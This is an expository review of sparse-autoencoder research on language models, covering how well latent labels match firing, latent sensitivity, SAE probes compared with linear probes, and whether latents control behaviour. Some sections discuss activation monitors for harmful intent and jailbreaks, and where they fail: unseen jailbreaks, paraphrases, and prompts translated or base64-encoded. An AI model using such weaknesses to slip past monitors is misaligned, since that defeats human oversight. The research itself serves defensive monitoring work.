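One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a default label about coding syntax and web development. A sentence about an HTML template, written to match this label, gave an activation of 0. The researchers instead labeled the latent as responding to Dart, a programming language, and a sentence about Dart code gave an activation of 136, well above the previous recorded high of 81. Someone using this latent to find texts about web development would miss most of them.

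Another latent, in Llama 3.1 8B, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" The label fits the examples because "hates" is such a verb, but a sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate the latent.

He and colleagues trained a model called SAEExplainer to write better labels. It receives a latent's decoder direction and proposes six labels, and another model writes four texts from each label. Training favors labels whose texts activate the latent most strongly. For one latent, an early label about naval ships and their specifications succeeded on none of its ten sentences. After two rounds of training, the label described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and succeeded on all ten of its sentences.

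Across the six layers, SAEExplainer's labels succeeded 27% to 58% of the time. They beat the other labels in every layer, but partly because SAEExplainer's training rewards almost the same thing the test measures. The near-miss test with people is better evidence of improvement. In that test, people using SAEExplainer's labels chose correctly for about 44 of 50 latents.

A label can pass the label-to-text test and still be too narrow. If a latent fires on texts about the Royal Navy and on recipes for fish pie, every sentence written from the label "Royal Navy" could activate the latent. Reading a sample of the texts it fires on would reveal the recipes. He et al. also found that choosing labels for high activation tends to narrow their meaning.

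A failed sentence is harder to interpret. The label may be wrong, or it may be right but the latent doesn't activate on some of the texts the label describes, for example because of absorption.

### Sensitivity to similar texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They collected 15 passages on which a latent fired, each with ten tokens of context on either side. From these, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new passages with the same traits in common and about the same variety. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In early trials, adding a label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

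A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad imitations. To check this, people compared 102 texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples, and only one seemed unrelated. They also rated 83% of the 24 real activating texts as indistinguishable. That second sample is small, but the result suggests that most of the failures came from the latents.

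The researchers then compared sensitivity with the SAEBench interpretability score in a Gemma Scope SAE with about one million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the texts that resembled their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Most latents did well, but the interpretability score is little help in spotting the exceptions, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

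In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at an SAE width of 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at a width of one million. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven kinds of SAE from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs.

These averages exclude latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and latents that fired on fewer than 90% of their own passages after those were shortened. These filters removed 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The second filter keeps a latent from failing only because the short passages lack the context it needs, but it favors simple latents that depend on a few nearby words. The second filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98 across 112 SAEs from SAEBench. Average sensitivity fell as width increased at every cutoff the researchers tried, so that trend is more reliable than the averages.

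A latent can have high sensitivity and low recall. Suppose the 196 texts that latent A correctly fires on are all news reports about weapons inspections, while the 804 it misses are treaties, memoirs and laboratory manuals. The new passages will also read like news reports about inspections. Latent A could fire on all of them and have a sensitivity of 100%, but its recall would still be 19.6%.

### The limit on active latents

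A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values on each token, so a small change of wording may stop a latent from firing. To test this, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it.

They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k. For rare latents, which they defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity changed as follows:

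| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k lowered sensitivity by about 15 percentage points, while changing the width made little difference. Raising k also improved reconstruction, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would tend to favor one with less reliable rare latents.

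The researchers attribute the loss to crowding at the cutoff between the latents that TopK keeps and those it sets to zero. The last latent kept and the first one rejected had almost equal scores on about 10% of examples when k was 32, and on 54% when k was 128. Latents close to the cutoff were also the most likely to stop firing after a paraphrase. In the group nearest to the cutoff, 94% of firings disappeared, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest above it.

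This result conflicts with the sensitivity study by Tian and colleagues, which found higher average sensitivity in SAEs with a higher L0. The conflict may come from the studies' different models, kinds of SAE and test texts. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, whereas a detector normally applies it to each token separately. Another possible reason is that a higher k keeps weak activations that a lower k would remove. Weak activations are easily lost in a paraphrase, so they lower average sensitivity even if the latent's strong activations are as stable as before. If so, a lower k would not necessarily improve a detector's recall.

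Activations close to a latent's threshold may generally be less stable than those far above it. In a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, paraphrasing the text removed 62% of the activations closest to the latent's threshold, but only 1.5% of those farthest above it. A user can therefore measure how far above the threshold a latent usually fires on the concept, and expect unstable results if the distance is small.

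Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem during training by adding a penalty that applies when a latent active on the original text does not score clearly above its closest rejected competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no change in reconstruction, so paraphrasing still stopped these latents from firing nearly half the time. The method raised sensitivity by 1.7 points in a Qwen model and lowered it by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B.

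Part of the gain in GPT-2 may come from latents firing more often. In a separate check, the repaired latents fired on 75.5% of true paraphrases, up from 69.0%, but also on 50.7% of paraphrases of unrelated texts, up from 45.2%. A detector built on them would gain some recall and produce more false alarms. The repair also requires training a new SAE, so it doesn't help someone who wants to use a published one.

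### Replacing activations with predictions from labels

If labels described exactly when and how strongly latents fire, activations predicted from the labels could replace those computed by the SAE's encoder. Paulo and Belrose tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), using an SAE and a transcoder on Pythia-160M, a small language model. A transcoder is built like an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Theirs had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time.

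Llama 3 8B read each latent's label and a text, and predicted, on a scale from zero to ten, how strongly the latent would fire on the last token. The researchers rescaled these predictions to match the usual distribution of each latent's activations. They kept the 32 largest, passed them through the decoder and put the result back into Pythia. Pythia then predicted the next token about as badly as it did when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. The experiment with the SAE gave a similar result.

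The main problem was that the labels predicted firing far too often. Their specificity, the share of silent cases in which the label correctly predicts silence, was about 80%. Each token has more than 32,000 silent latents and only 32 that fire, so this specificity produces over 6,500 false predictions of firing per token. Even 99% specificity would produce more than 300. Rescaling removed many of the false predictions, but it also removed correct ones.

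This test is much harder than checking one label, because the errors of thousands of labels add up and the predicted strengths must also be accurate. Some of the failure comes from the rescaling, which the researchers had to estimate from a limited sample. With a more accurate rescaling, the model did better than with zeros.

Low specificity matters for a single latent too. An average latent in the transcoder fires on about one token in 1,000. If its label wrongly predicts firing on 20% of the other tokens, more than 99% of the label's positive predictions will be false. A text's fit with the label is therefore very weak evidence that the latent fires on it, and a user has to run the latent on the text to find out. Paulo and Belrose found that labels with higher detection scores had higher specificity, and they suggest that showing the labelling model contrasting examples from very similar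 latents could make labels more precise.

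## Does a latent detect a concept as well as a trained probe?

Measuring a latent's recall requires labelled texts, which could also be used to train a linear probe. The latent is therefore worth using as a detector only if it detects the concept about as well as the probe or has some other advantage.

Studies that compare SAEs with probes test three different classifiers, often under the same name:

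- one latent with a threshold
- a probe trained on the values of a few selected latents, from two to about 1,000
- a probe trained on the values of all the latents in an SAE

A person who picks "biological weapons" from a list of labels is using the first method, a single latent. The other two methods learn a weight for each latent, so one latent can fire on examples that another misses. A good result for a probe on 32,000 latents is therefore weak evidence that any one of them detects the concept well.

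In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a single latent also can't outperform the best linear probe on the same activations. A latent with a threshold has the same form as a linear probe, so it is one of the classifiers that probe training chooses among. It can do better than a trained probe only if training doesn't find the best one, for example because the labels are few, wrong, or taken from texts unlike those the detector will be used on. This argument doesn't cover probes on several latents, because each latent's cutoff applies before the probe adds up the values, so the result isn't a linear function of the activation.

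Most of these studies report AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with a high AUC can still have poor precision when the concept is rare. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 and a recall of 90% also flags about 2.2% of the texts without the concept. The company with a million messages a day would get about 22,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones.

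### One latent

The largest comparison is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline ran on the front page. Their classifiers read the activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Most of the study concerns groups of latents, but the researchers also looked for the best single latent for each task in an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Some of the results were:

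| Task | AUC of the best latent | Label of that latent (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 0.999 | rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | basketball teams, players and terms |
| Message is spam | 0.907 | text messaging and SMS |
| Person is an actor | 0.830 | well-known actors and film personalities |
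| Headline is from the Obama presidency | 0.782 | strings of numbers |

A single latent can detect a simple concept very well, but a high AUC doesn't show that it detects the intended concept. One latent, labelled as responding to mathematical and programming notation, had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks. It also perfectly separated short moral scenarios from long ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it was tracking text length.

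The "living room" latent had the opposite problem. Its label was right, but the latent missed some cases the label covers. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64. They also tried the phrase in English and 15 other languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. Someone who needs to detect the concept in English text could still use it.

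### A few selected latents

For their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between training texts with and without the concept. They compared this classifier with five methods that use the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activation's principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

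They designed the test to imitate how a practitioner would choose a probe. For each task, they picked the raw-activation method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. If SAE probes are a useful addition, the second test AUC should be higher on average.

With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because an SAE discards some information and a probe with plenty of data has little need of its help. They therefore tried four harder conditions:

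1. Scarce data: they trained on as few as two examples.
2. Class imbalance: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
3. Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
4. Covariate shift: they tested on eight datasets of altered texts, such as translations or names with changed spelling.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting of the first three conditions. Under covariate shift, they often did worse than logistic regression. The procedure may have disadvantaged them somewhat, since adding several SAE probes creates more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. But they also did worse in direct comparisons. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, they also did not beat the raw-activation methods in the first three conditions.

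The researchers compared eight kinds of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer kinds gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. An SAE's width also made little difference, while a higher L0 gave better probes.

### Pooling across tokens

The experiments above use only the activation at the last token. If a text mentions a pathogen in its second sentence, that activation may contain little information about it. Pooling combines the values from all tokens into one set for the whole text. This accounts for much of the apparent advantage of SAEs in earlier work.

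In 2024, Bricken and colleagues built preliminary classifiers for biological weapons by training probes on all latents, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. Using each latent's highest value in the prompt as input, these probes beat raw-activation probes on every synthetic dataset but did slightly worse on the "human" dataset. The team had added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data, which improved results on every dataset except "human".

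The raw-activation probe used the highest value of each dimension across the prompt. Taking the highest value treats latents and raw activations alike, but it suits latents better. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its highest value shows whether its concept appears anywhere in the prompt. A single activation dimension usually doesn't represent a concept, and its highest value may come from an irrelevant token.

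Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger competitor, an attention-pooled probe. It learns two directions, q and v, and computes

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + aₙ(xₙ · v)

where xₜ is the activation at token t. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest on the tokens where xₜ · q is largest. The probe thus learns which tokens to read as well as what to look for.

They tested this on a random sample of 60 tasks, using 128 latents. SAE probes that read the last token beat the last-token baseline 2.2% of the time. SAE probes that used each latent's highest value beat it 19.6% of the time. When the researchers allowed both sides to choose between last-token and pooled probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Four of the tasks show how the gap varied:

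| Task | Last-token probe | Best of six SAE probes | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline is from the Trump presidency | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Text contains "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Answer about the physical world is right | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.867 |

The six SAE probes differed in L0 and in how they combined the tokens, and the table shows whichever had the highest test AUC. This selection favours the SAEs, but their AUC was still 0.03 to 0.07 lower on the two harder tasks. On the Trump headlines, they beat the last-token probe and tied with the attention-pooled probe.

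Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a more favourable result for probes on all latents. They summed each latent's values over the text, then set the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic classifier on these binary values usually beat both a raw-activation probe and a word-frequency classifier on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic text. For toxicity detection in several languages, its F1 was 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for selected latents.

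But their raw-activation probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used every token. The results for transfer between languages are also less clear, because probes on all latents had the highest peak scores, but probes on 10 to 50 selected latents had a higher average and varied less. Summing activations across tokens also has a drawback for long texts, since a latent that fires at just 0.3 on each of four tokens passes the cutoff of 1.

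Kantamneni and colleagues found that the same conversion to ones and zeros made probes on their pooled latents worse. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare the two papers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, and warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. Both papers examined pooling, and they also differ in their data, classifiers and method of selecting latents.

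Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI also found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used the probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE was not trained on data for these tasks. The SAE probes took the highest value of each latent across the text and used about 1,000 latents selected from 512,000. The raw-activation probes used the last token or simple pooling, so learned pooling might have narrowed the gap.

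Tillman and Mossing prefer another method to SAE probes when there is enough computing power. They ask the model whether the text contains the concept and train a probe on the activations this question produces. This method needed less training data, but it requires running the model again on each text, whereas an ordinary probe can reuse activations the model has already computed.

### Harmful intent and unseen jailbreaks

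A detector of harmful requests has to catch requests disguised in ways that were absent from its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected SAEs to do well at this. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), they reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation.

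The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary instructions from another. Some harmful requests were disguised with four jailbreaks, texts that try to make a model ignore its safety training. Some prompts had added instructions that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words of a harmful question rather than answer it. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making a prompt harmless.

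The dense probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse, though it sometimes came close after the team trained the SAE further on chats with the model. Probes on two to 50 latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. On the new prompts, probes on five or more latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe but were usually still slightly less accurate. The few-latent probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe in the move to new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

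The team had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with a latent or small group of latents. They suggest several explanations for the failure and guess that more than one applies. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the dense probe succeeds by adding up many small cues. The SAE probes may have relied on latents that track accidental patterns in the training data. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE learned it badly. The SAE certainly lost some information, since probes trained on its reconstruction did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activation. Similarly, where Bricken and colleagues found that their latents did worse than the raw activations, adding the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct closed the gap.

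Readers objected that the comparison favours probes by design. One commenter pointed out that the experiment starts with a human definition of harmful intent and clean examples of it, and that a linear probe is close to ideal for such a task. The SAE may have found the model's own, slightly different concept. A latent for that concept would help people understand the model but would score worse on human labels.

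Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not perform better in this comparison. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which has little to do with SAEs. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would have people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use.

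The DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. They also acknowledged that they no longer knew whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

The objection is a good reason not to judge how well SAEs describe a model by this result. It matters less to someone who wants a detector, because they also start with a human concept. If they have enough labelled examples to train a probe, this experiment suggests that a probe is the better choice.

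### Personal data at Rakuten

The main evidence from a working product supports the opposite conclusion. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Missing any of these was a serious error. For privacy reasons, the developers could train the detector only on synthetic messages.

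The detector runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the model that answers the user. An SAE with 32,768 latents processes the small model's activations, and a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) labels every token using the latents' values. The competing probes applied boosted decision trees, a random forest or an attention mechanism to the raw activations. The developers tried logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based classifier for their main SAE and raw-activation probes, and kept the best one for each.

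On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than every other probe, and it lost less accuracy than the raw-activation probes when moved from synthetic to real data. It also did better in most tests with wrong training labels. On synthetic data, the raw-activation probes did as well or better when all the messages were in English.

A small language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task was as good as the SAE probe at marking the exact boundaries of personal data, and better at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire still prefers probes for a system that must detect many things, because adding a probe takes few extra resources and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

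Staff at Goodfire and Rakuten wrote the report, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in showing that these methods work. Outsiders can't repeat the most important test because the real messages are private. The comparison does include strong alternatives, though, and some of the reported results are unfavourable to the SAE probe. A larger limitation for users of single latents is that the random forest combines latents, and the report doesn't show that any one of them reliably detects an address.

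### Why the results differ

The studies vary in several ways at once:

| Study | Latents used | Tokens used by the SAE probe | Raw-activation competitor | Usually ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 | last, or pooled | five methods, or attention-pooled | raw activations |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | pooled, or one fixed position | linear probe | raw activations |
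| Bricken and colleagues | all | pooled, or last | last token, or simple pooling | latents on synthetic data |
| Gallifant and colleagues | all | pooled | last token | latents |
| Tillman and Mossing | about 1,000 | pooled | last token, or simple pooling | latents |
| Goodfire | all | each token separately | decision trees, or attention | latents |

Latents outperformed the baselines only in studies that used about 1,000 latents or more. The number of latents may not be the cause, since most of those studies also used weaker baselines. Goodfire's study is the exception, because its SAE probe also beat attention probes. None of these studies found that one latent, or a few dozen, usually beats a well-trained probe.

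Latents should have an advantage over trained probes when labelled texts are scarce, because the SAE has already learned its directions from unlabelled text. But picking the latent that best matches the labels also requires labelled texts. Suppose there are ten labelled texts and 16,000 latents, and each latent fires on a random half of the texts. About 16 latents will match all ten labels by chance. Most real latents fire more rarely, so chance matches are less common, but with so many latents, some may still fit a small sample by luck. Choosing a latent by its own label, instead of by its fit to the labelled texts, avoids this problem but introduces the problems described in the previous section.

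A latent can also help when the labels are wrong. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It often fired on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these were faulty. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations. Classifiers that had learned more from the labels repeated more of the labelling errors. On all the test sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

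How well a classifier handles a change in the data depends on which latents it uses. The "living room" latent failed on French because it responds to an English phrase. Bricken and colleagues tested their probes on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their probe on all latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for their probe on raw activations. Assuming the same bell curves as before and a recall of 90%, the probe on latents would flag 12% of harmless prompts and the probe on raw activations would flag 30%.

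Goodfire suggests that its shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Other factors it mentions are the Japanese text, the labelling of individual tokens, and the SAE's small size relative to the model's activations, which may have made feature splitting less likely. It hasn't established which of these mattered.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests a different kind of shift, in which familiar features occur in new combinations. It trains the same kind of probe on the values produced by several methods. Probes on SAE latents matched linear probes or did worse. The best method was given the true dictionary and searched for the right sparse values separately for each input, which suggests that better latent values could help. One linear probe kept an AUC of about 0.93 on the new combinations even though a measure of how well it had recovered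 the underlying features fell to 0.07.

Latents have a clearer advantage for finding out what a classifier has learned. Smith and colleagues inspected latents that separated their two training datasets and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training their final probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the dense probe's success, and the comparison understates how useful the SAE was.

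Other methods can find such patterns too. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The latent was easier to use because public tools provided labels and example texts for it. An SAE also separates several patterns that a single probe direction would mix together.

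## Why can a latent track a concept without controlling it?

The detection tests described so far don't change any activations, so they can't show how the model's later layers would respond to a change. Yet people often choose a latent because its activations correlate with a behaviour, then intervene on it to change that behaviour.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that observed activations and outputs generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. They also measure how far off the usual predictions are in four language models.

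### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose activations have two dimensions, x₁ and x₂, and three texts give the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Model A's output is x₁ + x₂ and model B's output is x₁ − x₂. Since x₂ is 0 on every text, both models output 1, 2 and 3. But adding 4 to x₂ would raise A's output by 4 and lower B's by 4.

Suppose a ReLU latent has encoder direction (1, 0), no bias and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). It fires at 1, 2 and 3 on the three texts, so its value matches the output exactly in both models. Steering by 5 adds (3, 4) to the activation, which raises A's output by 7 and lowers B's by 1. More texts of the same kind would not help you tell which model you have.

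The general proof starts with any model that fits the data and adds to its output a linear term that is zero on every observed activation. The new model fits the data equally well, but you can choose the term to give the intervention any effect, positive or negative. Correlations, differences in average activation and probe weights are the same for both models because they depend only on the observed data.

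The result rests on five assumptions:

1. The intervention adds something to the activations and leaves the later layers as they are.
2. The behaviour of interest is the model's own output, such as the log-probability of an answer, apart from rescaling and random noise.
3. The output changes smoothly with the activations.
4. The models that count as possible include every model you can make by adding a linear term to another.
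5. On average, the intervention pushes activations partly in a direction in which the observed ones never differ.

The fourth assumption is the easiest to dispute. Training does not produce arbitrary functions, so someone who knew enough about trained language models might rule out many of the alternatives. But a limit on how quickly the model's slopes can change would not be enough, because adding a linear term doesn't affect that rate.

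Whether the fifth assumption holds depends on the data. A set of n prompts can differ in at most n − 1 directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so each group covered at most ten directions, while a Gemma-2-2B activation has 2,304 dimensions. Typically, over 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. Activations from a large, varied corpus might differ in every direction, in which case the proof would not apply. Even then, a correlation could give a wrong prediction, for reasons explained below.

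Computing the model's gradient solves this problem because it gives the slope of the output in every direction, including those in which the data never vary. Model A's gradient is (1, 1) and model B's is (1, −1), so a single text is enough to tell them apart. You can compute the gradient if you have the model's weights, but not from a record of activations and outputs alone.

### Intervention attribution

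Intervention attribution uses the gradient to estimate what a particular intervention does to a particular output. The formula is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where H stands for the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) is the output, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to the activations, ∇F(H) is the gradient, and E is the average over prompts. For steering by 5, Δ is 5 times the decoder direction. For ablation, it is minus the latent's value times the decoder direction, at every token where the latent fires.

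In the example, the attribution is (3, 4) · (1, 1) = 7 for model A and (3, 4) · (1, −1) = −1 for model B. Both values are exact because the models are linear. In a real model, the slope changes during the push, so the attribution is a first-order estimate that assumes the starting slope holds throughout. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation used to compute gradients in training.

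To compare this with evidence from activations, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that predicts the output from how far the activation extends along the latent's decoder direction. The slope of this probe implies a change in the output for any given push. They prove that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

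The Stein residual comes from curvature. Suppose the activation is a single number, either −1 or 1, and the output is its cube, which is also −1 or 1. A linear probe fitted to these two points has a slope of 1, but the cube has a slope of 3 at both, so the attribution for a push of 1 is three times the probe's prediction.

The omitted-variable term comes from a variable that changes with the latent in the data but stays fixed during the intervention. If two numbers in the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first will have a slope of 1, even though changing the first number alone does not change the output. Feature splitting and absorption can cause this mismatch by spreading a concept over several latents whose values depend on one another. It also happens when a latent matters at an earlier token but the probe reads only the last token.

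The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the intervention varies between prompts. Ablation removes more where the latent fires more strongly, and the output may be especially sensitive to the latent on those prompts. Suppose the activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is a quarter of the activation squared. The slope is then 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. Multiplying the average activation, 1, by the average slope, 0.5, suggests that ablation will lower the output by 0.5. But multiplying the edit by the slope on each prompt and then averaging gives an attribution of −1. The covariance is zero for steering by a fixed amount. In the experiment, including the covariance reversed the sign of the estimated effect of ablation for 4% to 26% of the latents, depending on the model.

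### Predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital or language, completing simple sums, and giving a word's antonym or last letter. The output was the log-probability of the right answer. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mostly learn to tell answers apart.

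The latents were chosen with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks latents by their importance for predicting the output and accounts for correlations between them. For steering with these latents, the attribution was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's prediction.

Each group had few prompts, so the probe's slopes were noisy, and noise alone can make slopes look too large. In a simulation where noise was the only difference, the typical ratio was between 7% and 23%, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap. The evidence is weaker for single latents. The gap was statistically clear for 227 of 756 latent-task pairs. The slope and the attribution both clearly differed from zero in 141 pairs, and they had opposite signs in 27 of those.

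The more useful test is ablation, because it compares both predictions with what the model actually did. The researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the log-probability, in standard deviations for the task:

| Model | Right sign: gradient | Right sign: probe | Average error: gradient | Average error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
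| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes did worse than chance because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there. For about 30% to 37% of the combinations in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probes predicted no change or almost none while the attribution was larger.

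A probe on readings averaged over the whole prompt removes most of this handicap. Its predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in about half of the cases in the Gemma models, 34% to 40% in GPT-2 and 16% in Llama, and they were usually several times too large. This fairer comparison still favours gradients, but by less than the one in the table. In some models, the gradient predicts signs better than sizes. The gradient's predictions had a correlation of over 0.9 with the real effects in GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

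These are short prompts with one right answer, and the effect is a change in that answer's probability. To make a model write about biological weapons or avoid the subject, someone first has to express that aim as a number whose gradient they can compute.

### The "Turkish" example

One prompt for Gemma-2-9B was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI had selected 39 latents for this task, and Guo and colleagues ablated the one it ranked first and another that it ranked 23rd. They did the same on two more prompts:

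| Prompt | Answer | Unchanged | Without the 1st latent | Without the 23rd latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Turkey, people commonly speak | Turkish | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Most people in Lebanon speak | Arabic | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.462 |
| Italy's most widely spoken language is | Italian | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

On the Turkey prompt, removing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd, but it barely affected the answer because the output was almost insensitive to that latent's direction. The gradient predicted rises of 0.012 standard deviations for the top latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the actual rises of 0.015 and 0.201.

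The top-ranked latent had a large importance score because its activations helped predict how confident the model would be. But the researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to have outperformed FDFI on the task. The example therefore illustrates that a latent can track a concept without controlling it, but doesn't show how often this happens.

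### How large a push the estimate can handle

In the example with the quarter of a square, the estimated effect of ablation was −1, but the actual average change is −0.5. Setting an activation of 2 to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and ablating an activation that is already 0 changes nothing. The first-order estimate is too large because it assumes a constant slope, while the actual slope falls as the activation shrinks.

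For very small pushes, the estimate is almost certain to be right. Guo and colleagues steered with 380 combinations of latents and tasks in which the probe had an especially large slope, and the attribution had the right sign every time. But these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, so the test mainly confirms that the gradients were correct.

In the next test, each push was as large as the latent's maximum activation in the test data. Among the latents FDFI had chosen, the attribution still had the right sign for about 95% to 98%, compared with 65% to 83% for the probe. The attribution's error was more than half the size of the attribution itself for 4% to 24% of latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this share rose to between 65% and 74%, but the attribution was still closer than the probe to the real effect for at least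 95% of latents.

Many uses of steering need pushes at least this large. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, for example, clamped its latent to ten times the maximum. In this experiment, the model's most likely answer changed in 5% to 22% of cases at the maximum and in 30% to 68% at five times the maximum. The estimate thus becomes less reliable at the strengths where steering starts to have visible effects. It can still help someone rule out latents before testing the rest at full strength.

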